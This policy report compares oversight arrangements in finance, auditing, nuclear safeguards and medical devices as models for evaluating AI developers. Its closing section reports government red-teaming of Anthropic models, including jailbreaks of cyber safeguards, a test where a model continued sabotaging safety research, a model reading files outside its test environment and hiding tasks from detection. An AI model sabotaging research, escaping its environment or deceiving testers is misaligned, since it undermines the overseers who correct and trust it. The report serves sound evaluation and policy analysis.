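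An investor-paid rater can be less accurate than an issuer-paid one. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. The improvement Xia found therefore probably came from having an independent rival rather than from the rival's superior skill.

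Investors are biased too, since those who own a bond want its rating to stay high and those who have bet against it want the rating to fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones in 2013. Egan-Jones had falsely declared that it did not know which way its subscribers had bet, when its staff knew some of their positions. An AI evaluator funded by a developer's competitors or insurers could come under similar pressure to exaggerate the risks.

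This way of paying is also hard to sustain. Rating agencies originally charged users, but switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. Becker and Milbourn cite the suggestion that cheap photocopying partly caused the switch, because investors could pass ratings on to others who had not paid. A public report on an AI developer would be even easier to share, which strengthens the case for compulsory payment.

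### What makes a rival strict

The source of payment explains part of the difference between these markets. Garages were paid by the motorists whose cars they tested, and they became more lenient when they had competitors, whereas a rater paid by investors seems to have improved its rival's ratings. But S&P was strict even though it was paid by the insurers it rated.

Much of the remaining difference depends on who relies on the verdict. A business that buys insurance wants to know that the insurer will be able to pay claims, and brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. A good rating from a strict agency is therefore worth money to a sound insurer. A motorist gains nothing from passing a strict emissions test, because the people who breathe the exhaust never see the certificate. The harm from a dangerous AI model could likewise fall on people who are not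 the developer's customers. Customers might pay more for a model that had passed a strict reliability test, but they would have less reason to pay for a strict test of whether the model could help someone attack a third party.

The client's power to refuse a second opinion also matters, and it depends on how much information is available without the client's help. Egan-Jones could rate companies against their wishes because large borrowers publish detailed accounts. Becker and Milbourn point out that this does not work for complicated securities built from bundles of loans, because issuers can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. An AI developer's internal models are more like those securities, so an evaluator paid by someone other than the developer would need either a legal right to information or rules requiring developers to publish much more of it.

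### Two auditors, one opinion

In a joint audit, two firms divide the work of examining a company's accounts and sign a single opinion, so the company cannot choose the more flattering of two reports. France has required joint audits of listed companies since the 1960s and later extended the rule to other companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. France also requires the two firms to review each other's work.

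Denmark required its listed companies to have two auditors from 1930 until 2005. After the requirement ended, some companies kept both auditors and others dropped one, so researchers could compare the two groups as well as the periods before and after the change.

*Leaving a Joint Audit System* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that companies which switched to one auditor paid lower fees in the short term, but only if one firm had dominated the joint audit. The saving may therefore have come from a discount by a firm that wanted to keep the whole job, rather than from ending duplicated work. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits cost more, but found no significant difference in audit quality. A later study by Holm and Thinggaard also did not find better quality under joint audits.

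These studies measured audit quality by "abnormal accruals", the part of a company's profit that rests on estimates and timing and that its ordinary business does not explain. A large figure may mean that managers manipulated the accounts, or just that the company had an unusual year. Denmark also has few listed companies, so the studies could have missed a modest improvement. The results are good evidence that the second auditor did not bring a large benefit, but weaker evidence that it brought no benefit at all.

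The evidence on voluntary joint audits is more favourable. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012), in *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Swedish companies, which could choose whether to have a second auditor. Those that did had more cautious accounts, lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings, and they paid considerably higher fees. But a company that volunteers for extra scrutiny is probably more careful to begin with. Statistical controls cannot fully remove this difference, and the contrast with Denmark, where the law had required every company to have a second auditor, suggests that it matters.

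*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014) offers a theoretical reason for the disappointing results. In its model, pairing a large audit firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than the large firm would have gathered alone, because the two firms free ride on each other. People usually expect two auditors to gather better evidence than one and to be more expensive to bribe.

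Splitting liability for mistakes can make auditors less willing to pay for additional checks. Suppose an additional check costs $80,000 and reduces the chance of missing a $1 million error by ten percentage points. An auditor liable for the whole loss saves $100,000 on average by checking, so it does the check. If two auditors would split the loss equally, each saves only $50,000 on average, so neither will pay for the check alone. They could share its cost, but each would then have to trust the other to do its part properly. If each were liable for the full loss, either would have reason to do the check.

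Two evaluators jointly examining an AI developer could have the same problem, particularly if a well-known organisation took on a smaller partner. Their report would need to state who checked what, so that neither could blame the other for a gap. The accounting research measures the finished accounts, not what companies told their auditors, so it gives no direct evidence on whether a developer would tell two evaluators more than it would tell one.

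The table sorts the cases by who chose the overseer, who paid, and whether the overseers shared their findings.

| Case | Who chose the overseer | Who paid | Shared findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch's growth in corporate bonds | Issuers chose whom to pay, but S&P and Moody's rated almost every bond | Issuers | Ratings were public, but each agency worked separately | More generous and less informative ratings; researchers dispute the cause |
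| New York emissions tests | Motorists | Motorists, at a fixed price | None; each garage tested alone | More passes, mainly for cars whose tests were easier to manipulate |
| S&P's entry into insurance | Insurers | Insurers | Ratings were public, but each agency worked separately | A stricter second rating and finer grades from A.M. Best |
| Egan-Jones's coverage of companies | The agency, without needing the company's consent | Investors | Ratings went to subscribers | More responsive S&P ratings and more bad news from managers |
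| Danish joint audits | Companies, which had to have two auditors until 2005 | Companies | Both auditors signed one opinion | Higher costs and no clear gain in quality |
| Swedish voluntary joint audits | Companies, which could choose to have one or two | Companies | Both auditors signed one opinion | More cautious accounts and higher fees, though careful companies may have been likelier to volunteer |

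## Shared inspection in nuclear safeguards, medical devices and cloud services

Overseers in some other fields share an examination but reach separate conclusions, unlike joint company auditors, who have to agree on one opinion. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way since the 1970s, medical device regulators began in 2014, and European financial authorities are only starting. Most of the evidence describes how these arrangements work. The few measurements count inspectors' days or participating companies, so they do not show whether the inspected party disclosed more.

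### Two inspectorates in one nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. When these safeguards began to apply to plants in the European Community, the European Commission already had its own inspectorate under the treaty of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), with powers to inspect plants, require records and impose sanctions. Two official bodies were then checking the same material.

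The treaty in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) divides safeguards work between the IAEA and Euratom. Plant operators report to Euratom, which keeps the central accounts and tells the IAEA every month what material has moved. The IAEA needs the consent of Euratom and the states for each inspector it wants to send, and if they keep refusing, its governing board takes up the matter. Under the original rules, IAEA inspectors entered with Euratom's and observed their work whenever that was enough. They could do more if the need was urgent and unforeseeable. Both bodies took samples from the same randomly chosen batches. Euratom gave the IAEA its working papers for inspections that IAEA staff had attended, and its reports on the others.

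Euratom can ask the IAEA to read especially sensitive design information on Euratom's premises instead of receiving a copy. The IAEA can return to read it again. A second overseer then adds less security risk, because there is no second set of documents to steal. An AI developer could similarly let several overseers read its most sensitive test results in one secure room, although the readers could still tell others what they had seen.

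The public learns very little from these inspections. The IAEA may not publish what it finds or pass it to other states. To publish even a summary of the material under safeguards, it needs a decision by its board and the agreement of the states concerned or Euratom.

### The dispute over duplication

In practice, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated much of each other's inspection work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in 1990 and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough. The two inspectorates were also developing separate video surveillance systems. At one plant that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, the IAEA alone spent 650 person-days a year, where a person-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours.

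*How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* (1997) reports that a joint review in 1991 found this was far more inspection than the IAEA carried out elsewhere and wasted the agency's resources. In April 1992 the head of the IAEA and the responsible European commissioner signed the New Partnership Approach, although they had not settled all the details. In November 1993 a British minister was still looking forward to the end of the negotiations (Hansard, 1993).

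The new rule was "one job, one person". At an ordinary reactor, for example, a single inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could make the quarterly visit, with quality checks so that the other body could rely on the result. But the IAEA refused to delegate its responsibilities to Euratom. It insisted on access to all the information it needed and on drawing its own conclusions.

The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, attribute the fall partly to the closure of two large facilities. Changes in the IAEA's own practice also contributed, alongside sharing. At a German uranium fuel plant, effort fell from 450 person-days to 65, largely because the IAEA stopped doing more than its own criteria required and sent one inspector to each interim visit.

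These figures show that inspectors spent less time in the plants, but not whether the shorter inspections were better or worse at catching a diversion. If the old duplication had occasionally revealed something that a single inspector missed, a count of person-days would not show it.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention a benefit of the partnership that is the closest thing to evidence on disclosure, though they do not measure it. Operators sent precise details of planned production and shipments in advance, which helped both inspectorates plan their visits. Operators also faced fewer conflicting demands. This suggests that coordination can make disclosure more timely, perhaps because an operator is more willing to prepare one good answer than two different ones.

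### Sharing the cameras

The partnership also replaced some inspectors with equipment that both bodies used. Euratom staff could install and remove sealed surveillance cameras on the IAEA's behalf. The seals were meant to reveal tampering, and other devices recorded where each camera had been, so the IAEA did not have to rely on Euratom's account of how the cameras were handled. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

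Sharing equipment has since become routine. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) notes that national and regional authorities supplied cameras for joint use and developed software to review the data. The European Commission is also helping build a tool that detects objects in surveillance images.

When two bodies share cameras, both can miss the same event because it happened outside the cameras' view. Seals guard against tampering but do not help if a camera is badly placed. Two AI overseers sharing a log of a model's actions would similarly need to check that the developer had not altered it and that it covered every system they cared about.

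### Brazil, Argentina and the hidden centrifuges

Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint inspectorate called ABACC in 1991. An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA came into force in 1994. According to NTI, an American nuclear-security non-profit, each country reports its stocks and movements of nuclear material to ABACC, whose inspectors then audit the records, count and measure the material, check seals and cameras, and take samples. ABACC writes an assessment and sends it to the authorities of the country concerned.

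The IAEA's *Accord du 13 décembre 1991 entre la République argentine* (1994) requires ABACC to send the IAEA its inspection reports too. The two bodies normally take samples from the same items at the same time, but they must reach their conclusions independently. They also separately examine each plant's design information, whereas the 1973 agreement had Euratom and the IAEA do this together. As in Europe, sensitive designs can stay in the country that owns them.

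ABACC publishes its number of inspections (107 in 2014, for example) and an overall conclusion. Its annual report released in 2015 stated that it had found no sign of diversion. The IAEA publishes a yearly Safeguards Statement, which it says is based on its own verification work and all other relevant information available to it (IAEA, 2024). Outsiders can therefore read both agencies' conclusions but see little of the evidence behind them.

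A 2004 dispute over Brazil's Resende plant shows why the second verdict can matter. The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Brazil wanted to cover the centrifuges during inspections to protect what it said was a valuable design. In April, the foreign ministry announced that ABACC had already accepted its proposed inspection procedures, according to EBC's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). The IAEA had not accepted them and kept asking to see more. Brazil had an obvious interest in making the IAEA look unreasonable, but the episode suggests that an overseer close to the inspected party may settle for less.

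The IAEA got some of what it wanted. Brazil barred the agency's inspectors from viewing much of the plant in April but reportedly let them see the centrifuges' pipes and valves in October, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes an apparent compromise under which Brazil could hide the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings in later parts. The IAEA would also add seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the machines.

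Inspectors can accept covered centrifuges because they can account for the uranium without knowing how the machines work. Suppose a plant starts the year empty, receives 1,000 kg of uranium and ships 940 kg. Its books should show 60 kg still on site. If inspectors find only 55 kg, the plant has to account for the other 5 kg. In practice, inspectors must also allow for measurement error and check how enriched the uranium is.

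Measuring the uranium could neither confirm nor refute persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding covertly obtained foreign technology at Resende. Some experts also doubted that safeguards at such plants could rule out undeclared activity. An evaluator who can query an AI model but not inspect its training is in a similar position. The evaluator also has a further problem, because dangerous abilities can't be totalled in the way that would reveal a missing 5 kg of uranium, so a developer can leave out a test without creating a discrepancy in the remaining results.

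Joint inspection may also have helped Brazil and Argentina avoid giving inspectors wider access. Most countries with full IAEA safeguards have accepted an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places. Neither country had signed one when Squassoni and Fite wrote. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, recognised the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol. An AI developer might similarly point to a joint examination as a reason to refuse a more thorough one.

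### One audit for five medical device regulators

Nuclear inspectors work for public bodies, whereas regulators in the Medical Device Single Audit Program leave inspection visits to private auditors. The program's members are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The European Union and Britain take part only as observers.

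A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have recognised. The auditor visits the factory and checks whether its methods for designing, making and monitoring devices meet the rules of the countries involved. Mafnas explains in *FDA's Utilization of MDSAP Audits* that each regulator then reviews the report independently. The regulators share the evidence but can disagree about what to do.

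The audit replaces only part of the regulators' own work. The FDA may accept it instead of a routine inspection, but still sends its own staff to investigate a suspected problem, check that a company has fixed one, or inspect in connection with a product's approval. These inspections can reveal what the private auditor missed. The FDA can also compare its findings with the auditor's, but it mostly visits companies that are under suspicion or seeking approval, so the comparison would be less informative about other companies.

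The manufacturer has more control over this audit than a nuclear operator has over an inspection. It hires the auditor, and the audit covers only the regulators it has contracted for, according to Outsourced Pharma (2019). Canada made the audit compulsory, while the other members left it optional. Even in Canada, a manufacturer can presumably choose among the recognised auditors, so it could shop for a lenient one. The laboratory experiments described earlier suggest that auditors are lenient more because the client chooses them than because the client pays them.

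Manufacturers were slow to join the regulators' 2014 to 2016 pilot. Medtech Insight's *FDA Report* noted that the regulators wanted 330 but had only 45 at the halfway point. By July 2015, auditors had carried out about ten audits and the regulators had received six reports, according to RAPS's *Medical Device Audit Program Needs More Industry*. An optional audit appeals mainly to companies that sell in several of the participating countries. A vendor's guide, MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP 2026 Revised Audit Approach*, still describes the programme as essential for manufacturers active in Canada, Brazil or Australia, but of little extra value to those that sell only in the United States and Europe.

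After the pilot, the regulators who had set up the programme concluded, through its governing council, that the scheme was viable. A viable audit can still find fewer faults than five separate inspections would, and it can vary from one auditing organisation to another. It is also not necessarily cheaper for every company. Outsourced Pharma presents fewer interruptions as the main benefit, and a company that needs only one regulator's approval may pay for more auditing than it needs.

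A fair test of the differences between auditors would use random assignment and repeat visits, as the Gujarat experiment did. The regulators already receive reports in a common format, so comparing their auditors would be easier than comparing AI evaluators, who have no common format.

The public sees even less of this programme than of nuclear safeguards. The FDA confirms in its FAQ that the regulators do not publish the list of participating manufacturers, so hospitals cannot use it to compare audited and unaudited suppliers. Because a missing audit is hard to notice, it puts no pressure on manufacturers to volunteer for one.

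### Banks that audit their cloud suppliers together

European banks run much of their business on computers owned by a few cloud companies. A bank must be able to audit a supplier it depends on for critical work, but a cloud company with thousands of customers would struggle to host a separate audit for each, and few banks have the expertise to examine it alone. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing therefore let banks pool their audits with other customers of the same supplier, using their own auditors or an outside firm. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a consortium of European financial companies, has audited large cloud suppliers in this way.

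In these audits, the banks' contracts give them access to the supplier. The banks agree on what to examine, and a joint team collects the evidence and shares the results with them. Each bank remains responsible for deciding whether the supplier is safe enough for its own purposes. Unlike in the medical device programme, the supplier does not choose the auditor. The banks also have a direct interest in finding faults, because a failure would harm them. But a pooled team is likely to concentrate on systems that matter to most members, so a bank with unusual needs may have to do some of its own auditing.

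Banks can also rely on certificates and audit reports from the supplier, but under the guidelines they should not rely on these alone over time for critical work. Similarly, customers of an AI developer who commission an audit together can ask their own questions, whereas an audit commissioned by the developer covers only what the developer and its auditor agreed on.

### Joint examination teams

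The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives financial authorities direct powers over the most important technology suppliers. The European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate suppliers as critical, and one of the three leads the oversight of each. The lead authority works through a joint examination team of its own staff and staff from the other European authorities and from national supervisors of the financial companies that use the supplier.

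The lead authority can demand documents, question staff and enter business premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Outside the EU, the authority can carry out an inspection only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. This significantly limits its oversight of suppliers whose main engineers work in the United States.

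After an examination, the lead authority sends recommendations to the supplier and to national supervisors. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not. Although the examination teams have strong powers to obtain information, the lead authority can't force the supplier to comply. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial companies to stop using the supplier's services. Suppliers pay fees for the oversight but have no say in who examines them.

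The three authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. The list included companies in the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP groups, as well as Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and Tata Consultancy Services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Act concerns whether financial companies can keep operating when technology fails, not whether a model is dangerous.

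These teams have therefore been operating for about a year at most. The Act does not require the authorities to publish the teams' findings. It requires public disclosure mainly when something goes wrong, for example when a supplier ignores recommendations without a good explanation, and normally when the lead authority imposes a penalty. The public could therefore learn nothing about a cooperative supplier's first examination. The case that pooled audits and examination teams lead to fuller disclosure still rests on how the rules should work, not on measured results.

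### What each arrangement shares

| Arrangement | Access | Who reaches a conclusion | What the public learns | What has been measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Euratom | Treaty rights, with consent to each IAEA inspector; sensitive designs stay on Euratom's premises | Each body separately | General conclusions | Inspectors' time, which fell |
| IAEA and ABACC | Treaty rights, with consent to each IAEA inspector; Brazil could cover parts of its centrifuges | Each body separately | General conclusions and numbers of inspections | Numbers of inspections |
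| Medical device audit | A private auditor hired by the manufacturer | Each regulator separately, from one report | Not even the list of participants | Enrolment and whether the scheme was workable |
| Pooled cloud audit | Contracts between the banks and their supplier | Each bank, from shared results | Usually nothing | No effect on disclosure |
| Joint examination team | Legal powers in the EU; consent needed elsewhere | One lead authority, after consulting the others | Mainly penalties and unexplained refusals | No effect on disclosure yet |

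Nuclear inspectors have the most complete access to what they check, largely because they have defined it so narrowly. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs to establish where the nuclear material is. A joint examination team has a broader task and can ask for almost anything relevant, but it has to know what to ask for. An AI overseer's task is broader still, so a treaty-style promise to request only the minimum information would probably protect the developer more than the public.

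Independence depends on who gathers the evidence as well as who signs the conclusion. Each medical device regulator forms its own view, but they all read the same report, and a single auditor decides what goes in it. The IAEA is more independent of its partners because it makes some measurements itself and can refuse procedures that they have accepted, as it did at Resende. The joint examination teams leave individual supervisors the least independence, because they issue a single set of recommendations to each supplier. That spares the supplier conflicting demands, but a national supervisor who disagrees has less opportunity to say so in public.

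All five arrangements protect secrets by limiting what outsiders can read. This probably makes companies and governments more willing to admit inspectors, although no one has tested how much more they disclose. It also means the public must trust the overseers' conclusions. When two overseers reach separate conclusions, as in nuclear safeguards, outsiders have at least a chance of noticing a disagreement.

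## Government testers: the United States and Britain in 2026

The British and American governments each employ specialists who can examine the same AI model and reach separate conclusions, but no treaty or law entitles them to see it. In September 2026, the British testers did not examine an important Anthropic model, which makes it possible to compare what the public learned with and without them.

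### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat the safeguards that should block harmful requests. It also studies whether models might work against the people who use them. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

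Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models and develops methods for measuring them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, as Stan notes.

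The US and British institutes first tested models together in late 2024, when they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests, and their joint reports presented the results side by side, so readers could see where different methods gave different answers. The reports don't show whether joint testing led the companies to disclose more, because they did not compare what the companies told both institutes with what they would have told one.

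A wider network of national institutes has also run joint exercises since November 2024, first on models that anyone can download and later on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The institutes wanted to learn whether a test gives the same result in another language or laboratory. They found that many small differences in method change a score, and knowing this should make future results easier to compare. But testers don't need permission to examine a downloadable model, so these exercises provide little evidence of what a developer would share with several governments at once.

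### How Britain lost and regained access

Anthropic released its new model on 1 September 2026 in two versions. Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block risky requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards and is available only to approved users.

A week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, although similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging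 access" to a different institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

On 24 September, Politico offered a different explanation, citing the White House request mentioned earlier that American officials test new models before the British institute does. It attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Kelly linked the request to models released two days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

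The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access, which he said his government had worked closely with the Americans to achieve. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But according to Stan, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

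Several parts of this account are on the record. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model. Narayan confirmed that early access would continue.

The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. An unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions about the reversal. Narayan's announcement makes the request more believable, because without a request he would have had little to negotiate.

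The request may not explain why the institute missed Mythos 5.1, because the first reports described a decision by Anthropic. The American official's claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with the British results that Anthropic published with two earlier models in June and July, unless American testers had finished first both times.

Anthropic may have held the model back from British testers for security reasons. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, mentions an incident during the British institute's testing and Anthropic's pause of some outside cyber evaluations. If security was the reason, the case shows how a developer responds to a risky test rather than to competing governments.

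### What the British tests had revealed

Developers publish a long report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published in June, includes the British institute's results on hacking, safeguards and behaviour, partly in the institute's own words.

The hacking tests used simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 took over one small company network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, which no model had passed. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. But it warned that the test networks had no human defenders and little of the security software that real companies use.

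The institute also tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its staff found a way to get the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to carry out a complete one.

Other outside testers had less success against the same safeguards. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known methods of defeating them and got no harmful answers. A private competition received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded, although participants could not use automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on either test alone, its safeguards would have looked much stronger. The British testers probably did better because they developed a new attack, which suggests that testers' skill and freedom matter more than the number of attempts.

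The most worrying British result concerned sabotage of AI safety research. The testers gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already started undermining a research project, then observed whether it continued. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and 1% for two others. Mythos 5 did not start any sabotage itself in the institute's tests. The institute cautioned that a model might never face such a record in real use.

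The company published the 14% figure in the body of the card but left it out of the executive summary, which described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's recent models. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed a sevenfold increase over Mythos Preview. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result, but it still chose how prominent to make it.

These tests also depended on unusually close cooperation between the AI Security Institute and Anthropic. To make the tests realistic, the institute used a private connection that showed how likely the model was to choose particular words. Its staff had earlier run sabotage tests on unreleased models under the same collaboration. An outsider who bought access to Fable 5 could not have repeated this work.

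The institute also publishes results on its own website, so the public does not depend entirely on the developer for them. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Because the institute tests several companies' models, it can also show trends across the industry. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February, then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded the new trend.

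### What was missing for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 has no section on British testing. Its sections on outside testing name four testers, whereas the card for Mythos 5 names at least eight. The table compares the outside testers' results in the two cards.

| Subject | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | UK institute | None listed |
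| Strength of the cyber safeguards | UK institute, Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE and an unnamed partner | Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs |
| Ability to automate AI research | METR | METR |
| Sabotage of safety research | UK institute | None listed |
| How easily people can monitor the model's reasoning | UK institute | None listed |
| Comparison with other companies' models on harmful behaviour | UK institute and Meridian Labs | None listed |
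| Conduct when running a simulated business | Andon Labs | None listed |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and files | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |

The missing network tests would have been especially useful. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. The company also wrote that the model was getting closer to its higher risk tier, for models that can conduct whole cyber operations by themselves. The British network tests are much closer to a whole operation than exploiting a browser flaw is. Without them, readers of the September card could not tell whether the new model would have got past step 21.

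They also could not tell whether the 14% figure for continued sabotage had gone up or down. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was better than its earlier released models at completing some hidden tasks without detection. But a model can become better at hiding sabotage without becoming more inclined to commit it, so the company's result does not replace the British one.

The public lost independent results, but the September card does not suggest that Anthropic became less open about its own findings. In the card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models, and that a partner had caught it reading files outside its test environment. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low", as it had done in an August report.

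Independent results matter partly because the company's own tests miss problems. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught the file-reading incident and several earlier incidents in cyber tests. After noticing the problem in the new model, the partner found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Fable 5 had been on sale since June, so even a large group of testers had missed this before its release.

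Outsiders also struggle to check a developer's own measurements. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of its strongest results, some of which depended on internal software and private methods. This problem existed even with the British tests and got worse without them.

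Their absence made no visible difference to the evidence on chemical and biological weapons, because neither card lists a section of British results on that subject. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent assessments of these risks.

Narayan's October announcement was about models not yet released, so it did not cover the missing September results. If British testers find that a later model continues sabotage more often than Mythos 5 did, readers will not know whether the increase began with Mythos 5.1 unless the institute also tests 5.1.

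### How far the comparison can be trusted

This comparison is a very small natural experiment, with one developer and one model that the British institute did not test. The models also differ, since Mythos 5.1 was an update released less than three months after Mythos 5, and Anthropic may have thought it needed fewer outside tests. But the release was not minor. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary, called Fable 5.1 the most capable model available to the public at its release.

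Anthropic was also changing its rules for all outside testers. According to the September card, they must now keep the company's blocking software on as a security measure. If Anthropic had applied this rule to the British institute, the institute would have struggled to measure what the model could do without safeguards, even with early access. The list of testers also no longer includes Andon Labs or ALICE, and a request about a foreign government does not obviously explain their absence.

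Earlier American restrictions had not ended British testing. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both models down worldwide to comply. The restrictions were temporary, and Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 included British network tests. September therefore looks more like a break in an established arrangement than the end of a gradual decline, but this does not show who caused it.

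The comparison shows that when the institute did not test a model, the public lost certain kinds of evidence that the remaining testers did not replace. It cannot show whether Anthropic told those testers more or less than before.

### The rules that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for the American government's own reviews of frontier models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the government gained no authority to approve or block a release. American testing therefore also depends on developers' consent, though a request from the White House probably influences an American company more than one from a foreign institute.

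The administration met its deadline of 1 August but would not reveal what the framework said, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would receive the details. Officials briefed invited companies, and staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended. Smaller companies and those that let anyone download their models were generally left out (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

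Axios expected the framework to cover government access up to 30 days before a release, confidentiality, security and companies' intellectual property. It was unclear whether any foreign government would count as one of the "trusted partners" that could also see models early, so the British institute could not tell whether the rules allowed what it had been doing since 2023.

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. One plausible reason is that the framework might reveal how officials test models' hacking abilities, which the president's order requires them to classify. Published tests could show hostile governments which attacks worry American officials most, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Companies may also share more secrets if they know the terms of sharing will stay private.

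These arguments justify keeping the tests secret more strongly than they justify keeping the rules secret. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, which agencies take part and what happens to the results without revealing the test questions. Keeping the framework from the public also does little to prevent companies from preparing for a review, because the companies under review can read it.

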